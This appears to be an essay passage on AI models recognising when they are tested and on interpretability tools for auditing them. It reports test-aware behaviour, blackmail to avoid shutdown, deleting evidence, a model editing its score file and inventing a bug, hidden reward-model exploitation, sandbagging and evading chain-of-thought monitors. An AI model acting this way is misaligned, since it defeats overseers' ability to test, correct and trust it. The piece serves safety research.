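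A simple formula shows how much the third step matters:

rate of misbehaviour in tests = a × p + (1 − a) × q

Here a is the share of tests that the model recognises, p is how often it misbehaves when it recognises a test, and q is how often it misbehaves when it takes the situation to be real. The developer wants to know q. Suppose p is zero and q is 10%. If the model recognises 90% of the tests, it misbehaves in only 1% of them. If it recognises all of them, it never misbehaves in a test, whatever q is.

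The fourth step is premature, though. Developers can reduce a by making tests more realistic, and they can also gather evidence from behaviour by watching what a model does in real use. Inspecting a model's internals has a similar weakness to testing its behaviour, because auditors of a language model mostly read its activity on particular inputs, and those inputs are usually tests too. By contrast, a doctor who had checked every curve in Caruana's readable pneumonia model knew how it would score any patient.

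### Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect scores

Anthropic faced this problem when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. One set of 100 prompts consisted of honeypots, invented situations in which the model could do something wrong and apparently get away with it. In one, a company's AI assistant has been leaking trade techniques to students, and a gap in the logging gives it a chance to delete the evidence. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) reports that Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved on none of the 100 prompts, compared with about 11% for its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. But Sonnet 4.5 also remarked in over 80% of its answers that the situation looked like a test. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested.

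With zero failures out of 100, a tester could normally be 95% confident that the true failure rate on such prompts is below about 3%. If only the 20 or fewer answers that didn't mention a test count as evidence about q, that limit rises to at least about 14%. The limit is higher still if the model recognised some of those tests without saying so.

The team looked for such silent recognition by comparing the finished model with a version from early in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The team trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer and listed the dictionary entries whose activity had risen most. On tests for misalignment, several of the top ten entries related to fake or fictional content. For the honeypots, the team measured activity on the prompts alone, so these entries couldn't simply reflect the model's own remarks about being in a test.

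A method that uses only the token scores of two models gave similar results:

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

Suppose that at some point in an answer the old model has a 1% chance of choosing the word "test" over the alternative, and the new model a 10% chance. With α = 1, the amplified chance is about 55%. When the team exaggerated the difference between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 this way, the model said more often that the honeypots were tests, and often said so earlier in its answer. The new model's token scores therefore contained signs that it recognised the tests even where it was unlikely to mention them, and the team could find these signs without examining the model's internal activity.

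Neither comparison shows that recognition changed what the model did. To test that, the team steered the model at every token by subtracting directions that might represent evaluation awareness. It tried 14 directions, ten of which were dictionary entries, such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four were differences in activity between paired sentences, such as one announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real one.

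| Test | Answers that mentioned a test | Misbehaviour before steering | Misbehaviour after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The 8–9% figure is the highest result from any of the 14 directions, most of which gave 5% or less, and the team had adjusted the steering strength to get as large an effect as it could without garbling the text. It is therefore not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in real use. The true rate could also be higher, because subtracting one direction may leave some recognition in place. The experiment does show that the model's score of zero depended partly on recognising the honeypots. The steered model still did no worse than Sonnet 4, which had misbehaved on over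 40% of the sabotage prompts.

### Side effects of steering

Any large enough change to a network's activity can disrupt it, and a disrupted model might delete files for that reason alone. The team therefore repeated the honeypot experiment with ten randomly chosen dictionary entries, scaled to the same size. The random entries reduced remarks about tests by a smaller amount and caused no misbehaviour. The team also discarded answers that a classifier marked as garbled.

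The random entries are a fair comparison for the ten chosen entries but less so for the four sentence pairs, because the team did not standardise the pairs' size. One of those pairs produced Anthropic's main example. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 refused to delete the evidence of the leak and did not mention a test. When the team steered it away from "undergoing testing" and towards "having a conversation", it worked through its routine tasks and then deleted the files without reasoning about whether it should. Anthropic accepts that the steering may have made the model carry out every available action, or may simply have made it reason less well.

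A direction could also combine two things, such as recognising a test and caring about ethics, so that subtracting it removes both. This is less likely because the paired sentences contain nothing about good or bad conduct, but Anthropic can't rule it out.

Evidence from the model's unsteered behaviour avoids these problems. The team took ten answers to each honeypot from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved slightly more often. Among the answers that didn't mention a test, the activity of four entries connected with fake content predicted misbehaviour better than chance, but only weakly. Recognition therefore probably has some effect without steering, though it accounts for little of the variation between answers.

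There are other reasons to think Sonnet 4.5 really had improved. Steering raised misbehaviour more in the earlier version, in some cases above Sonnet 4's rate, than in the final one, so later training seems to have done more than teach the model to recognise tests. Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that the model improved on tests it has no way to distinguish from real use.

Anthropic also points out that its results can be explained without strategic deception. Recognising a test might simply remind the model of its principles, much as a driving test reminds a driver to check the mirrors. In longer simulated conversations, steering mostly made the model go along with harmful instructions, and the model did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own. This is still a problem for anyone relying on the test scores, but it is less alarming than the hidden scheming that worries Amodei.

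### Words the model has not written

A newer method looks for concepts that a model is ready to put into words but hasn't mentioned. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. Its core is

word scores = W × J × h

where h is the model's activity at one token in one layer, and W contains the final weights that turn activity into a score for each possible token. The matrix J describes how a small change in h affects the last layer, at that token and at later ones, averaged over 1,000 texts. The highest-scoring tokens are therefore words that this activity tends to make the model say sooner or later. Averaging over many texts separates a general readiness to mention something from the quirks of one passage.

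For example, when a model has to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" partway through the layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that replacing the "spider" pattern with "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6, so the model uses this information. Gurnee and colleagues think such patterns work like the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists propose for conscious thought in people, a small shared store that many processes can use. They take no position on whether the model experiences anything.

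The researchers applied the lens to a scenario in which Sonnet 4.5, as an email assistant, learns that the executive about to shut it down is having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail" for the emails about the affair, "survival" for the shutdown notice, and "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. The researchers then removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments, such as "fictional", "scenario" and "simulation", and ran six versions of the prompt 30 times each. The model mentioned a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, or about 7%, up from none. In most of the altered runs, it still refused on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

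This roughly matches the honeypot result using a different method, so either result is less likely to be a fluke. However, the problem of combined meanings remains. One of the removed words, "fake", also appeared in the lens when another model, Claude Opus 4.6, failed to find a bug and decided to invent one. The same pattern may therefore help a model recognise both a staged scenario and its own dishonesty, and removing it could weaken both abilities.

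Lens readings from real audits vary in how much they add to the transcript. In one test, Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance but instead edited the file that contained the score. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. Anyone reading the transcript could have seen the edit, so the lens mainly helped to rule out an honest mistake. It was more informative when Opus 4.5 ignored alarming search results that an auditor had made up. The lens showed "fake" and "injection", which suggested that the model had taken the results for an attempt to manipulate it. This was hard to tell from its answer.

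Anthropic reports that over nine-tenths of the model's activity lies outside this workspace, which can hold a few dozen concepts at once. When researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace, the model named the wrong language for a Spanish passage but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Writing Spanish is so well practised that it doesn't depend on the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues warn that sufficiently practised misbehaviour might also bypass the workspace, in which case the lens would miss it.

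### Planted goals as a check on the tools

Nobody knows Sonnet 4.5's real tendencies well enough to check an audit against them, so researchers also test their tools on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known fault. In 2025 Marks and colleagues used one for an auditing game. Their model had learned to exploit supposed biases in reward models and to hide that it was doing so, as had the version of Haiku 3.5 that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave to AI auditors. Several teams had to work out what was wrong with the model without being told its goal. The game included both black-box access and access to the model's internals.

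Amodei writes that multiple teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders were one of several techniques, so the game shows that internal evidence can help, but not that it was necessary. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' version, searching the early training documents was often enough, and their tool for translating the model's internal activity into text helped auditors who lacked those documents. Outside auditors often can't search the training data, as developers usually can, so they have more to gain from access to the model's internals.

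Gurnee and colleagues tried the Jacobian lens on the model from the auditing game. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?", and never appeared for an ordinary version of the model. This is impressive, but the researchers knew which words to look for. An auditor who didn't might easily have passed over them in a list that also included "chat", "assistant" and "bot".

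Their other model organism is a real example of the second step in Amodei's argument. It had learned to cheat on programming tasks and then misbehaved more widely. After safety training, it behaved well in tests that resembled ordinary chats but still misbehaved in longer coding tasks. On 40 ordinary coding requests, the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of the model's answers, even when the request contained nothing to cheat on. It showed no such words on requests unrelated to coding. An auditor who used only chat questions would have missed the fault in both the model's answers and its internal activity.

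These successes may also depend on how the researchers planted the fault. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to have harmless quirks, such as false beliefs about baking cakes or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They also had 96 "student" models learn the quirks from other models' answers. If interpretability tools simply detected the quirk, the training method should have made little difference.

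It made a large difference. One tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity.

| How the model learned its quirk | Quirk correctly identified |
|---|---|
| Directly, average over the training methods | 41.1% |
| Directly, within the model's original training on pairs of better and worse answers | 10.8% |
| From another model's answers, average | 16.3% |
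| From the answers of a model trained on such pairs | 5.6% |

The oracle failed about nine times in ten in the second row, the case closest to how a fault might arise by accident. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training texts have an unnatural style, which leaves a trace that tools can detect. A student learns the quirk from ordinary answers without picking up this trace. The Jacobian lens and steering gave similarly uneven results, and sparse autoencoders produced too little signal to include in the main comparison.

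The tools also worked best when researchers could compare a model with an earlier version that lacked the quirk. Anthropic had earlier versions of Sonnet 4.5, but comparing the model with one of them can't reveal a fault that both have.

The models in this study had only about a billion weights, and the fault it examined, a fondness for submarines, is a poor proxy for deception. A large model that plans a deception might leave clearer traces or be harder to read. Until someone repeats the study with larger models and more serious faults, nobody can say how often these tools would miss a dangerous goal.

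That uncertainty limits what a developer can conclude from a clean result. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and has a tool that never raises a false alarm. If the tool finds 41% of hidden goals, a clean result lowers the chance to about 6%. If it finds 16%, the chance falls only to 8.5%. A tool that found 90% would lower the chance to about 1%, which is reassuring for most purposes but not when a single failure could be catastrophic.

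### Newer models and written reasoning

Newer models recognise tests at least as readily. Anthropic decided not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on an earlier set of blackmail and murder scenarios. The company explains in a passage of the system card, quoted by the software developer and blogger Simon Willison, that the model often said it was in a test and probably recognised other tests without saying so. The company therefore did not trust the results to show how the model would behave in a real situation of this kind.

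In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal activity appears largely to distinguish tests from real use. The effect on behaviour has been modest so far. Checking for test recognition is now part of a wider routine of internal checks. *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview, lists "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion" among the dictionary entries the company examined.

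Besides outward behaviour and internal activity, developers can examine the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer or act. A second model can check this text for signs of misbehaviour. The check requires no interpretability tools, but it works only if the model writes down the reasoning that would reveal the misbehaviour.

Monitoring a model's reasoning became less dependable with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls what it writes in its reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI told it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly in tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding that the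 decline appears across most output lengths, so shorter output alone probably doesn't explain it.

Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI asked the model to hide something. The company found no sign that Astra conceals messages in innocent-looking text, and its other tests suggest that Astra breaks safety rules less often than Sol did. But a model can become harder to check even as its behaviour improves. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

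Astra's architecture adds to the concern. It is a looped transformer, which passes the text through the same layers repeatedly, much as the Tiny Recursive Model does with a puzzle. This lets the model do more of its work between one written token and the next. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies might extend the technique until people can't follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard. The choice of training recipe can therefore also determine how much evidence auditors have.

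### Containment, realistic tests and the need for internal evidence

Developers can reduce risk without knowing what a model intends. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes safeguards that don't depend on interpreting the model's internal activity. Before using Astra widely inside the company, OpenAI isolated it more strictly, encrypted its weights and required it to pass alignment tests. OpenAI also monitors everything Astra does with tools and alerts staff who can stop it. Isolation protects against both deceptive and careless models, but only if they can't escape it. OpenAI tightened its controls after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026.

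Tests based on ordinary work give a model less reason to suspect that it is being tested. OpenAI ran Astra in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own programming tasks, and monitors flagged about half as many serious problems as with Sol. But six days after release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

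Anthropic drew a similar lesson from Sonnet 4.5. It wants internal audits to become a standard part of testing before release, but writes that even perfectly understanding a model's behaviour in contrived tests probably wouldn't be enough. Developers would still need to see the model act normally in realistic, high-stakes situations. Internal evidence was useful here because it showed that the tests were flawed and needed replacing.

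Whether a developer needs internal evidence depends on what it wants to claim. A company can show that a programming assistant seldom deletes the wrong file by counting mistakes in real use. It can't wait for such counts if the mistake would be irreversible, and tests can't replace them if the model recognises every test. Amodei's conclusion is therefore hard to avoid for claims about rare and disastrous actions, unless containment is strong enough to make those actions impossible. The existing internal evidence may still be insufficient, because the Jacobian lens can miss practised behaviour and the activation oracle missed most of the quirks that models had acquired in the more realistic ways.

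Companies that monitor real use could measure how much better internal evidence predicts misbehaviour than ordinary tests do. Before releasing a model, they could record two predictions of how often it will misbehave, one from ordinary tests and one from tests in which they use steering to suppress evaluation awareness. For Sonnet 4.5 on the honeypots, these would have been 0% and, with the most effective steering direction, 8–9%. After several releases, they could check which kind of prediction was closer to the rate in similar situations in real use. This would work only for misbehaviour common enough to count, but for those cases a developer could learn with fairly little effort whether steering reveals a model's real tendencies or creates new ones.
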